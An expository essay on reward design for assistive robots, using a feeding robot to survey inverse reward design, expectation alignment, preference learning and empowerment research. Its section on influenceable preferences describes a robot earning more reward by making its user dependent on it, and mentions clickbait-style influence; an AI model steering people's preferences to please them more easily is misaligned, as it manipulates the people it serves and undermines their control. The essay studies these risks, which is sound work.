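Suppose a designer tests a feeding robot only with thick yoghurt, which never spills, and gives spills a weight of zero. Any other spill weight would have produced the same behaviour in the tests, so the zero is not evidence of how much spills matter. When the robot is first given soup, it should therefore treat the spill weight as unknown. If the true weight could be 0 or 2 and force doesn't matter, Fast is worth either 10 or 4, whereas Slow is worth 8 in both cases. A robot that took the stated reward literally would choose Fast. *Inverse Reward Design* instead lets the robot avoid outcomes whose value is very uncertain, so it would choose Slow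 until it knew more. This caution is worse for users like B, who would have enjoyed the soup more with Fast.

A designer can also state a separate reward for each situation. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) treats these rewards as independent evidence about a single true reward. For example, the designer could write one reward for yoghurt and another for soup, without finding weights that work for both.

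The method assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states. The designer of a feeding robot isn't the person being fed, so their stated reward is good evidence that food should reach the mouth but weak evidence of how much a particular user minds a spill. The robot also needs accurate information about which rewards the designer considered. If the designer never tested soup and the robot assumes they did, it will treat a zero weight on spills as deliberate when it was an oversight.

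## When the person misjudges what the robot can do

A person may also leave spills out of a reward on purpose because they misjudge what the robot can do. In an invented case, user A, who strongly dislikes spills, believes that a new feeding robot has a self-levelling spoon, so A asks only for the food to arrive as quickly as possible. With such a spoon, this would be the right request, because Fast would spill nothing. But the robot has an ordinary spoon. It takes the request literally and uses Fast, the worst of the three motions for A.

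A's values haven't changed, and A reasons soundly from them, but A is wrong about what the robot can do. This differs from the problem in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, where people know how the arm moves but don't attend to everything they care about. Asking A to concentrate harder on spills wouldn't help, because A thinks there won't be any.

### The person's model and the robot's

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, give a formal account of such cases. They treat a reward as a tool that people use to get the behaviour they want. A domain is a Markov decision process without its reward:

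D = ⟨S, A, T, γ, s₀⟩

The robot's domain, D_R, describes how the robot and its surroundings work, while the person's domain, D_H, describes how the person believes they work. The two have the same states and starting state, but can differ in the available actions, their effects and the discount factor. In D_H, Fast never leads to a spill.

The expectation set, E_H, lists what the person expects to happen or not to happen. Each expectation has the form ⟨S_e, O, k⟩, where S_e is a set of states, O is one of the signs <, >, ≤, ≥ and =, and k is a number from 0 to 1. A policy π satisfies the expectation if

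Σ x^π(s) O k

where the sum is over the states in S_e, and x^π(s) is how often the policy visits state s, with later visits counting for less. A has two expectations, ⟨{spill}, =, 0⟩ and ⟨{food delivered}, >, 0⟩. Fast satisfies both in A's domain but only the second in the robot's.

Three definitions follow:

- A reward is human-sufficient if every policy that the person thinks the robot might choose for it satisfies all the expectations in D_H.
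- A human-sufficient reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for it in D_R violates an expectation.
- A policy is expectation-aligned if it satisfies all the expectations in D_R.

A's request is human-sufficient but misspecified, and Slow is expectation-aligned. The first definition also covers people who misjudge how the robot plans, because it depends on which policies they think the robot might choose.

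This work belongs to a field called human-aware AI. Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan (2024), in *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making*, use the term for systems whose designers have considered whether to model the people who will interact with them. They distinguish a model of the person's own knowledge, abilities and goals from a model of the person's beliefs about the robot. Qin and colleagues also call their robot human-aware, but it has only the first kind of model, which it uses to predict movements and estimate preferences. Mechergui and Sreedharan use "human-aware planning" to mean planning with the second kind. A standard assistance game does not include the second kind, because both players know the true effects of every action.

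### Two buttons

Mechergui and Sreedharan use a small example to show how far a false belief can undermine a stated reward. A robot can press one of two buttons, and it can't act after that. The left button leads to an unsafe state and the right button to a safe one. The person wants the safe state but believes that the left button leads there.

In this model, the robot earns reward for taking an action in a state. It can't act in either end state, so a reward function consists of just two numbers, r_left and r_right.

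1. In the person's model, the robot is certain to reach the safe state only if r_left > r_right. If the numbers were equal, it might press either button.
2. In the robot's model, it is certain to reach the safe state only if r_right > r_left.
3. No pair of numbers meets both conditions.

This proves the theorem that, for some pairs of domains and some expectation sets, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. The theorem also holds if the person assumes the robot will break ties in their favour, since the first condition then becomes r_left ≥ r_right, which still contradicts the second. If an engineer proposed a reward that worked, the person would reject it because they would expect it to send the robot to the unsafe state. But their expectations apply equally in both models, and pressing the right button satisfies them.

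Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that it no longer makes sense to speak of a true reward, which rules out methods that look for one, such as inverse reward design. The example doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The conflict arises because the person can reward only the buttons. If they could reward the robot for being in the safe state, a reward of 1 for that state and 0 for the other would be right in both models. More generally, whenever the person wants the robot to reach one goal state and never enter certain others, and this is possible in both models, a reward for the goal with a large enough penalty for the forbidden states is both human-sufficient and correctly specified.

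The example is still a good warning against the common mistake of rewarding the means instead of the end. Mechergui and Sreedharan cite evidence that people who write reward functions include their own ideas about how to do the task. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a related danger in rewards learned from people's choices. In its main example, even slightly confusing what is good in itself with what leads to it can cause severe misalignment.

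In the feeding example, A's own reward would be right in both models, favouring Fast with a self-levelling spoon and Slow with an ordinary one. But A has no reason to mention spills that A believes can't happen.

### Working back from the stated reward

Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm treats the stated reward as a clue to the person's expectations. It considers only two kinds of expectation: forbidden states, which the robot must never enter, and goal states, which it must visit. It also assumes that the robot knows D_H and that the person expects it to act optimally. It works as follows:

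1. Using the person's model, find the highest return that the stated reward allows.
2. For each state, check whether any policy with that return visits it. If none does, the state may be forbidden. If one does, the state can't be forbidden, because the person would have rejected the reward.
3. For each state, check whether any policy with that return avoids it. If none does, the state may be a goal.
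4. Using the robot's model, look for a policy that visits every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden state. If there is one, use it without asking anything.
5. Otherwise, find the policy that comes closest and ask the person about the states where it falls short. Turn the expectations they confirm into strict requirements, drop the others, and return to step 4.

The robot stops if no policy can meet the confirmed requirements. Each search is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. To find the closest policy, the program gives each doubtful state s a shortfall d_s ≥ 0 and minimises the sum of the shortfalls, subject to

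x(s) = d_s for each possibly forbidden state

x(s) + d_s ≥ ε for each possible goal

where ε is a small positive number. The published version has 0 in place of ε. The second condition is then always true, so a robot that followed it literally would have no reason to visit any goal.

We can apply this to A in a simpler case without Steady, where the robot can take either a quick route or a slow one. In A's model, the best policy takes the quick route and delivers the food, so the quick route and the delivery are possible goals, and the slow route and the spill are possibly forbidden. With an ordinary spoon, the quick route violates one of these conditions and the slow route violates two, so the robot first asks whether it must avoid spilling. A says yes. The robot then asks whether it must avoid the slow route and whether it must take the quick one. A says no to both, and the robot uses Slow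 after three questions. If B had made the same request, B would have said no to the first question and the robot would have used Fast.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world. In one, for example, the robot could use a moving walkway that the person didn't know about. These are the average results for the largest grid of each kind:

| Grid world | Size | Questions asked | Time in seconds | Expectations violated by a method that can't ask |
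|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four Rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

The last column gives results for a simplified form of inverse reward design, which rewards every possible goal and penalises every possibly forbidden state. The new algorithm never violates an expectation, but this follows from its design as long as the robot has the right model of the person and gets truthful answers. The comparison is also uneven because the simplified method couldn't ask questions. An older method that does ask questions failed to solve any of the problems within 30 minutes.

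In these grids, the robot earned rewards for being in states, and the person wanted it to reach one goal and avoid certain places. A single correct reward therefore existed whenever the task was possible in both models, so the experiments don't test the situation in the theorem. They do show that the robot can discover unstated expectations with few questions, but a program that knew the right answers replied to every question. 14 questions about one task could be too many for a person who finds communication tiring.

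### Requirements too obvious to mention

The earlier paper *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) studies requests for a particular result, with no numerical reward. For example, someone asks a household robot for a cup of tea, with instructions that include climbing a ladder to fetch the good tea leaves. The robot can't climb ladders, so if it considered only the request, it would use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard.

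The robot instead simulates the instructions in the person's model, where the ladder works. The simulation ends in a state where there is tea, the leaves are good and the robot has used a ladder. The true goal must be some subset of these facts. If the robot can achieve all of them in its own way, it does so without asking. Otherwise it asks about individual facts, starting with those that would explain why the person's instructions were longer than necessary. For example, wanting good leaves would explain the trip up the ladder.

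The questions have to be specific. Asking whether the person wants anything else is unlikely to help, because people don't list what they can't imagine being different. For example, someone asking for tea wouldn't think to say that it should contain water, but they could answer if asked whether they would mind tea without it.

In 13 of 25 standard planning problems, the robot asked no questions and still found a plan that was certain to satisfy the hidden goal. In the hardest case it asked an average of 29 questions, compared with 55 if it had asked about every fact. The person supplied a complete plan in these problems, which a tired user might not want to do.

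Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, study requirements about what happens on the way to a goal. For example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum, expecting to cross the river and pass through the city centre. They don't know about the metro, so they don't ask for a route above ground. The researchers call a state a bottleneck if every route to the goal passes through it. People may want the robot to visit some of the bottlenecks in their own model, but see no need to say so.

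Rewarding the robot for visiting a bottleneck doesn't always solve this. In another invented case, someone asks a robot to bring soup from the kitchen. They believe that it has to pass a counter where a carer checks the temperature, but the robot knows another way. Suppose it earns w for each step it spends at the counter and g for each step at the table, where it stays once it arrives. If each move takes one step, its options are worth:

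| Behaviour | Return |
|---|---|
| Go straight to the table | γg / (1 − γ) |
| Stop at the counter for one step, then go to the table | γw + γ²g / (1 − γ) |
| Stay at the counter | γw / (1 − γ) |

The second option is better than the first only if w > g, and better than the third only if g > w, so no choice of w and g makes it the best. In the person's model, where the robot can only pass the counter and continue to the table, any values would be acceptable. The impossibility theorem therefore also applies to some tasks in which the robot earns rewards for the states it is in.

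Tulli and colleagues avoid the problem by including in the state a record of which bottlenecks the robot has visited. The robot earns the reward for reaching the goal only if that record is complete. Their method also doesn't require knowing exactly what the person believes. It starts with a set of possible models of the person, collects the bottlenecks from all of them, and works out which combinations the robot can achieve. If the robot has to ask the person questions, it starts with the bottlenecks it can't visit at all, because if the person needs one of those, no plan will work and it can stop asking.

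On 8 × 8 grids, this took 3.2 questions on average. Asking about every bottleneck took 11.6 questions in three of the four environments, but only 3.2 in the fourth, which had few bottlenecks and where the method saved nothing. It also took over five minutes to rule out unachievable combinations. Tulli and colleagues ran only three trials per configuration and have not yet tested the method with people.

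### Finding out what the person believes

Even a set of possible models has to include something close to the person's beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that nobody can model these beliefs precisely, because there is no explicit list of the features people use. If the robot assumes A knows about the ordinary spoon, it will take A's request for speed to mean that A accepts spills.

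An imperfect model of a person's beliefs can still be useful. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) reports that, in experiments with roughly 1,000 people, AI partners that modelled people's beliefs about them significantly outperformed existing methods. However, those beliefs were about what the AI was trying to do, while a feeding robot's user may be wrong about what the robot can do.

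A robot might also learn the person's beliefs from their feedback. Gong (2022), in *What Do You Want Me To Do?*, studies robots that learn from ratings and preferences, and proposes estimating the reward and the person's beliefs together. Suppose someone gives Fast a good rating after it spills soup. They may not mind spills, or they may think the robot can't do any better. A robot that ignores the second possibility will learn too low a spill weight. But ratings alone may not distinguish the two explanations, so asking the person would help.

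Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether language models can find hidden goals when they are given the person's model, the robot's model and the person's plan. None of the models asked a question unprompted, which is unsurprising because the prompt told them to name the goals. When the researchers told them to ask questions first, the results were mixed. With one wording of the prompt, Google's Gemma named exactly the right goals on 47 per cent of block-stacking problems, up from 11 per cent. With another, Alibaba's Qwen fell from 52 to 37 per cent on problems about planetary rovers. Another language model answered the questions in the person's place and sometimes got them wrong. Gemma and Qwen were both fairly small models, so stronger ones might do considerably better.

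### A mistaken belief or a wrong reward

One could object that A's problem is an error of belief, not of reward. On this view, A would ask for the right thing after learning about the spoon, so the robot should explain that fast spoonfuls spill. Human-aware planning began with explanations of this kind, which bring the person's model closer to the robot's. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe goal alignment as the inverse, in which the robot leaves the person's beliefs unchanged, works out what they originally expected and tries to achieve it.

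Both descriptions fit A. The robot's reward differs from A's because it leaves out spills, and it leaves them out because of A's false belief. The two descriptions lead to different remedies. If the robot explains the mistake, A has to make the effort to follow the explanation and then restate the request. If the robot meets A's expectations without explaining, A will go on believing that the spoon levels itself and may make the same mistake with hot tea.

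A question without an explanation can also produce a misleading answer. Suppose C shares A's belief about the spoon, and the robot asks whether it must avoid spilling. C would rather not have spills and thinks avoiding them has no disadvantage, so C says yes. The algorithm then treats this mild preference as a strict rule, and the robot uses Slow, the motion C likes least. A feeding robot would do better to combine the two remedies by explaining that it can avoid spills only by moving more slowly, and then asking whether the person wants that. If the robot can't meet an expectation at all, it has to explain this anyway.

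A third remedy is to change the surroundings. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a greenhouse robot that someone asks to water the plants. The person expects it to use a watering can, but it uses a hose, splashes the heat lamps and starts a fire. Removing the hose beforehand would have prevented this. The paper's method counts the facts that differ between the final state the person expects and the one the robot reaches. Because the plan the person has in mind may be unknown, the method calculates the largest and smallest possible differences and looks for the smallest set of changes that brings both below chosen limits. It may recommend more changes than necessary, because it considers even plans that nobody would expect. In A's case, a carer could fit the self-levelling spoon that A thought the robot had.

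## Objections to a single fixed human reward

User A was wrong about the spoon but knew how much a spill matters. Most models so far assume that every user has this kind of knowledge. They also assume that the human reward never changes, that it is a single number, and that only one person's reward counts. Each assumption faces a serious objection.

### People who are still learning what they like

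In an assistance game, the person knows θ from the start, but a new user of a feeding robot may have to try the three motions to find out which one they like.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) analyses a simple version of this situation. In an ordinary multi-armed bandit, a player repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards are unknown. In the assistive version, the person suggests an option, and the robot sees the suggestion and then picks an option itself. The person experiences the resulting reward, which the robot never observes.

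If the person already knows the best option and suggests it more often than any other, the robot can choose whichever option the person suggests most. The expected total regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the two continue. The same rule can fail when the person is still learning which option is best. Suppose B tries Fast once, happens to cough, and asks for Steady from then on. The robot keeps serving Steady, so B never discovers that Fast is better. Chan and colleagues prove that such a pair can settle permanently on the worse option.

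The best reply is that the robot can help the person learn. It can keep trying every option, but less and less often, and otherwise choose the one the person has suggested most often. The average regret per round then falls towards zero, provided that the person suggests the option with the best results so far more often than any other option.

Chan and colleagues also trained robots to help simulated learners choose between four options over 50 rounds, with a reward of 0 or 1 in each round. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no help:

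| How the simulated person learns | Robot knows how they learn | Robot assumes they already know |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks options according to their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising but uncertain options | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally alone | −0.71 | −1.50 |

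The person who switches after every failure learns poorly alone but is the easiest to help, because each suggestion reveals whether the last result was good. In four of the five cases, a robot that ignored the person's learning was worse than no robot. The learners were all simple programs, and a feeding robot can't explore as freely as these robots did because some of its experiments could hurt someone. B still has a reward in this model, so answering the objection requires a better model of how people learn about their own rewards.

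Armstrong, in *Partial preferences and models*, raises a harder problem. Someone deciding whether to walk or run home compares a few things, such as tiredness and arriving on time, and ignores the rest of the world as long as it stays within a normal range. Let y₊ and y₋ be two settings of the things they are considering, and z everything in the background. They have a partial preference for y₊ if

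(y₊, z) is better than (y₋, z) for every z in the normal range

A user who prefers Fast to Slow may be thinking of lukewarm yoghurt at home. They may have no preference about hot soup at a wedding until someone asks, so the robot has nothing to infer yet. Armstrong later replaced this definition with a more general kind of ordering, which can also leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. A robot can ask about new situations as they come up, but its question may help create the preference that the user reports.

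### Preferences that the robot can change

If a person's preferences change, "maximise the human reward" is ambiguous, because their earlier and later rewards may favour different behaviour. If the robot can also influence the change, it may be able to obtain more reward by making the person easier to please.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

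⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, with T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

Here θ covers everything that affects how the person judges an outcome, including beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the state and θ. The process is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best under every reward the person could come to have.

Suppose someone can lift a spoon if the robot steadies their arm. The robot can do nothing, steady the arm or feed them. At first they value independence. After any meal at which the robot feeds them, they come to rely on it, and after any other meal they value independence again. They score a meal as follows:

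| | Robot does nothing | Robot steadies the arm | Robot feeds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values independence | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Relies on the robot | 1 | 2 | 9 |

If the reward they have at the time scores each meal, steadying the arm at ten meals earns 60 points. Feeding them every time earns 2 + 9 × 9 = 83, because they object only to the first meal. The robot therefore gains by making them reliant. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for what the robot should maximise, and all of them have drawbacks:

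| Standard | Reward that scores each meal | What the robot does here | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The current one | Feeds, if it plans for at least three meals | Encourages changing people to please them more easily |
| Final | The one they end up with | Feeds | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The one they start with | Steadies | Can lock in a preference they would outgrow |
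| Natural shifts | The one they would have had without the robot | Steadies | Can't aim for better preferences than would have developed anyway |
| Constrained real-time | The current one, with no influence on preferences allowed | Steadies | Rules out good influence too |
| Myopic | The current one, looking one meal ahead | Steadies | Can't plan, and can still influence people |
| Privileged | One that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Someone has to decide which is correct |
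| Unambiguous improvement | All of them, and each must rate the robot at least as good as inaction | Steadies, but may feed at up to three-quarters of meals | Often permits only inaction |

The initial standard looks safest here, but a robot following it would keep feeding someone who started out reliant, even if they later wanted to practise. This standard can also make people unhappy. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life. A robot that maximises his initial reward encourages him to become a poet and remain one.

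A shorter planning horizon isn't a general solution either. It removes the incentive to feed in this example, but some influence, such as clickbait, produces reward immediately, and its harm is visible only over a longer horizon.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the robot knows every possible reward and how each action changes it, so better inference wouldn't resolve the disagreement. A richer model can describe how a person changes, but someone still has to decide which of that person's preferences count. The best reply is that people often help friends whose preferences change, without a theory of which preferences count, and a robot might reach compromises that are just as acceptable. The examples are also invented to show that each standard can fail, so they don't indicate how often a feeding robot would change what its user wants.

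### Values without a common scale

The third objection is about the form of a reward function:

1. A reward function gives every outcome a number, so for any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good.
2. Some human values have no common measure, so some pairs of outcomes are neither equal nor ranked.
3. Therefore no reward function represents such a person's values completely.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, takes the second premise from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. On this view, no correct weights exist. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also objects that representing values by a utility function neglects this possibility. Comfort and independence are a more plausible example than spills and speed, which seem easy to compare.

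Benavoli and colleagues show what happens if a robot insists on an answer. Suppose that eating with full help scores 8 for comfort and 2 for independence, while eating alone scores 3 and 7. Someone who can't compare the two, but has to choose, might settle on a weight w for comfort and 1 − w for independence. They choose help if

5w > 5(1 − w), or w > 0.5

If a person's w varies from one choice to the next, with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the person chooses help about 84 per cent of the time. A robot that assumes a single reward treats the other 16 per cent of choices as mistakes. A robot has less reason to defer to someone who seems to make mistakes, as the earlier analysis of the off-switch showed. Forcing people to choose can therefore weaken their control over the robot, even if they are perfectly rational.

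Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they can't compare two options, and giving the robot a separate score for each value. One option is better than another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. They prove that deferring to a rational person is then never worse than acting alone or doing nothing.

Spizzirri objects that such methods only postpone the problem. The robot eventually has to act, so it must weight the values, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. Spizzirri thinks that asking about every decision is impractical for powerful autonomous systems. Asking is more practical at a meal, where one person is present and the choices are few, although it takes effort. He objects mainly to specifications that nobody can revise, and accepts that a fixed one is often adequate for a limited tool under outside supervision. A feeding robot that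 its user can stop and adjust is close to that description.

### More than one person at the table

A feeding robot also affects the carer who cleans up and the relatives who share the meal. The user's reward includes these effects only as far as the user cares about them, so a robot that serves the user perfectly may still treat other people badly.

The natural reply is to add their rewards:

r_total = r_user + λ × r_carer

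Suppose B's carer loses 0.5 points for each unit of spill. Fast, Steady and Slow are then worth −1.5, −0.5 and 0 to the carer, and 9.5, 8.8 and 8 to B. B's reward plus λ times the carer's is highest for Fast if λ is 0.5, for Steady if λ is 1, and for Slow if λ is 2. More accurate rewards for B and the carer wouldn't determine λ, because choosing it requires a judgement about how much each person should count.

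### Increasing a person's influence instead

A richer reward model can account for learners and carers by including how people learn and what others want. It can also represent changing preferences, although it can't settle whether the robot should serve a person's earlier or later self. Unformed and incomparable preferences are an objection to reward models in general, because the person may have no complete reward to infer. Some researchers therefore have the robot increase the person's influence over future states, called empowerment, without inferring a reward.

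Suppose a user opens their mouth wide, halfway or hardly at all, each equally often, and the robot responds to each signal with a different motion. The signal determines which of the three motions the robot makes, so the user has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of influence. If the robot uses Steady whatever the signal, the user has none. The calculation doesn't involve anyone's spill or force weights.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, define effective empowerment over a whole run as

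E = expected value of Σ γᵗ I(a_H,t ; s⁺ | s_t)

Here s⁺ is the state at a random later time, and the mutual information I measures how much the person's action helps predict it. "Effective" means the calculation uses the person's actual behaviour, whereas the original measure of empowerment uses the greatest influence they could have.

Computing this directly would require the person's policy, so the method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), estimates it from recorded runs:

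1. Neural networks convert situations and later states into vectors. Training gives a high dot product to a situation and the state that really followed it, and a low one to mismatched pairs.
2. One vector for the situation, φ, includes the person's action and another, φ′, leaves it out. With ψ as the vector for the later state, the robot's reward is

   (φ − φ′) · ψ ≈ log [P(s⁺ | s, a_R, a_H) / P(s⁺ | s, a_R)] + constant

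3. The robot learns a policy that maximises this reward, collects new runs and repeats the process.

The robot thus earns more when the person's action makes a difference to what happens. Myers and colleagues prove that, for a Boltzmann-rational person and a long enough horizon,

√E ≤ (β / e) × average human reward

High empowerment guarantees a certain level of reward only on average, over rewards spread evenly across all possible states, including unwanted ones such as soup spilled in the person's lap. It therefore guarantees little to any particular user. The proof also assumes that some pair of policies can reach every state from any starting point.

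In a grid world where the assistant moves blocks out of a simulated person's way, ESR did about as well as an earlier empowerment method with two blocks, though it learned more slowly. With five or more, it did much better, and the earlier method did worse than acting at random. Myers and colleagues also tested it in Overcooked with a partner that imitates human players:

| Kitchen | ESR | Inferring the reward | Earlier empowerment method | Acting at random |
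|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR scored 21 to 40 per cent higher than random actions. The comparison with reward inference is less impressive than it looks, because reward inference did worse than random actions in two of the three kitchens. No real people took part in the tests. In one run, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a different pot was nearly full. A cook who prefers tomatoes might appreciate an assistant that follows their lead.

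Empowerment would also suit the wheelchair users who preferred the joystick, but a tired person may want less influence. Suppose A, who always likes Slow best, loses 1 point by signalling before each spoonful. A robot that waits for the signal gives A 7 points, and one that uses Slow without waiting gives A 8. By the original measure, A has 1.58 bits of influence over the first robot and none over the second, so an empowering robot would keep waiting for signals.

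Effective empowerment has a different problem, which arises when A gives the same signal every time. The signal then doesn't help predict what happens next, so A's effective empowerment is zero whichever motion the robot uses, and the robot has no reason to prefer Slow to Fast. Myers and colleagues acknowledge a related risk with the example of a couple who decide to have a child. The child limits where they can go on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop them from having one.

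*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing code and avoids some of this effort. The assistant writes only text that is predictable to a language model, and leaves the important design decisions to the person. A feeding robot could similarly move its arm without asking and leave the choice of food to the user.

An assistant that empowers its user can also reduce other people's influence. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that moves boxes for a user while a bystander pursues their own goals. They generated 400 small grid layouts and compared each trained assistant with one that acted at random. Assistants that empowered the user reduced the bystander's influence in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants that inferred the user's goal did so in 49 to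 96 per cent, with the highest figure for those that could freeze the bystander.

Yang and colleagues then had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the bystander had lost influence, this increased the bystander's influence in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. Simulated characters on a grid are poor evidence about carers and families, but the results show that the choice of objective affects people it leaves out.

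Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, change both the measure of influence and the way the robot combines it across people. Let C(g) be the probability that a person would achieve goal g if they had it, with a discount for delay. Their power in bits is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum covers all possible goals, and a value of ζ above 1 favours goals that the person can achieve reliably. Because C depends on a model of human error, the robot doesn't offer as many options as possible. For a Boltzmann-rational person, the best number is about (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1). With ζ = 2, that is about six options if β is 2, and two if β is 1. If tiredness makes someone choose less reliably, they should therefore get a shorter menu.

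To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum is over people and ξ sets how strongly the robot protects those with the least power. If ξ is 2, no gain for three relatives, each with at least 1 bit, can make up for taking away a user's only yes-or-no choice. This protects people with severe paralysis well, but ξ, like λ, is a judgement about how much each person should count.

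Heitzig and Potham prove results about small invented situations but report no experiments. As a compromise with assistance games, they also suggest that the robot give more weight to goals the person probably has. Such a robot could learn that A usually wants Slow and no questions, but it would have to infer this from A's behaviour, which empowerment was meant to avoid.
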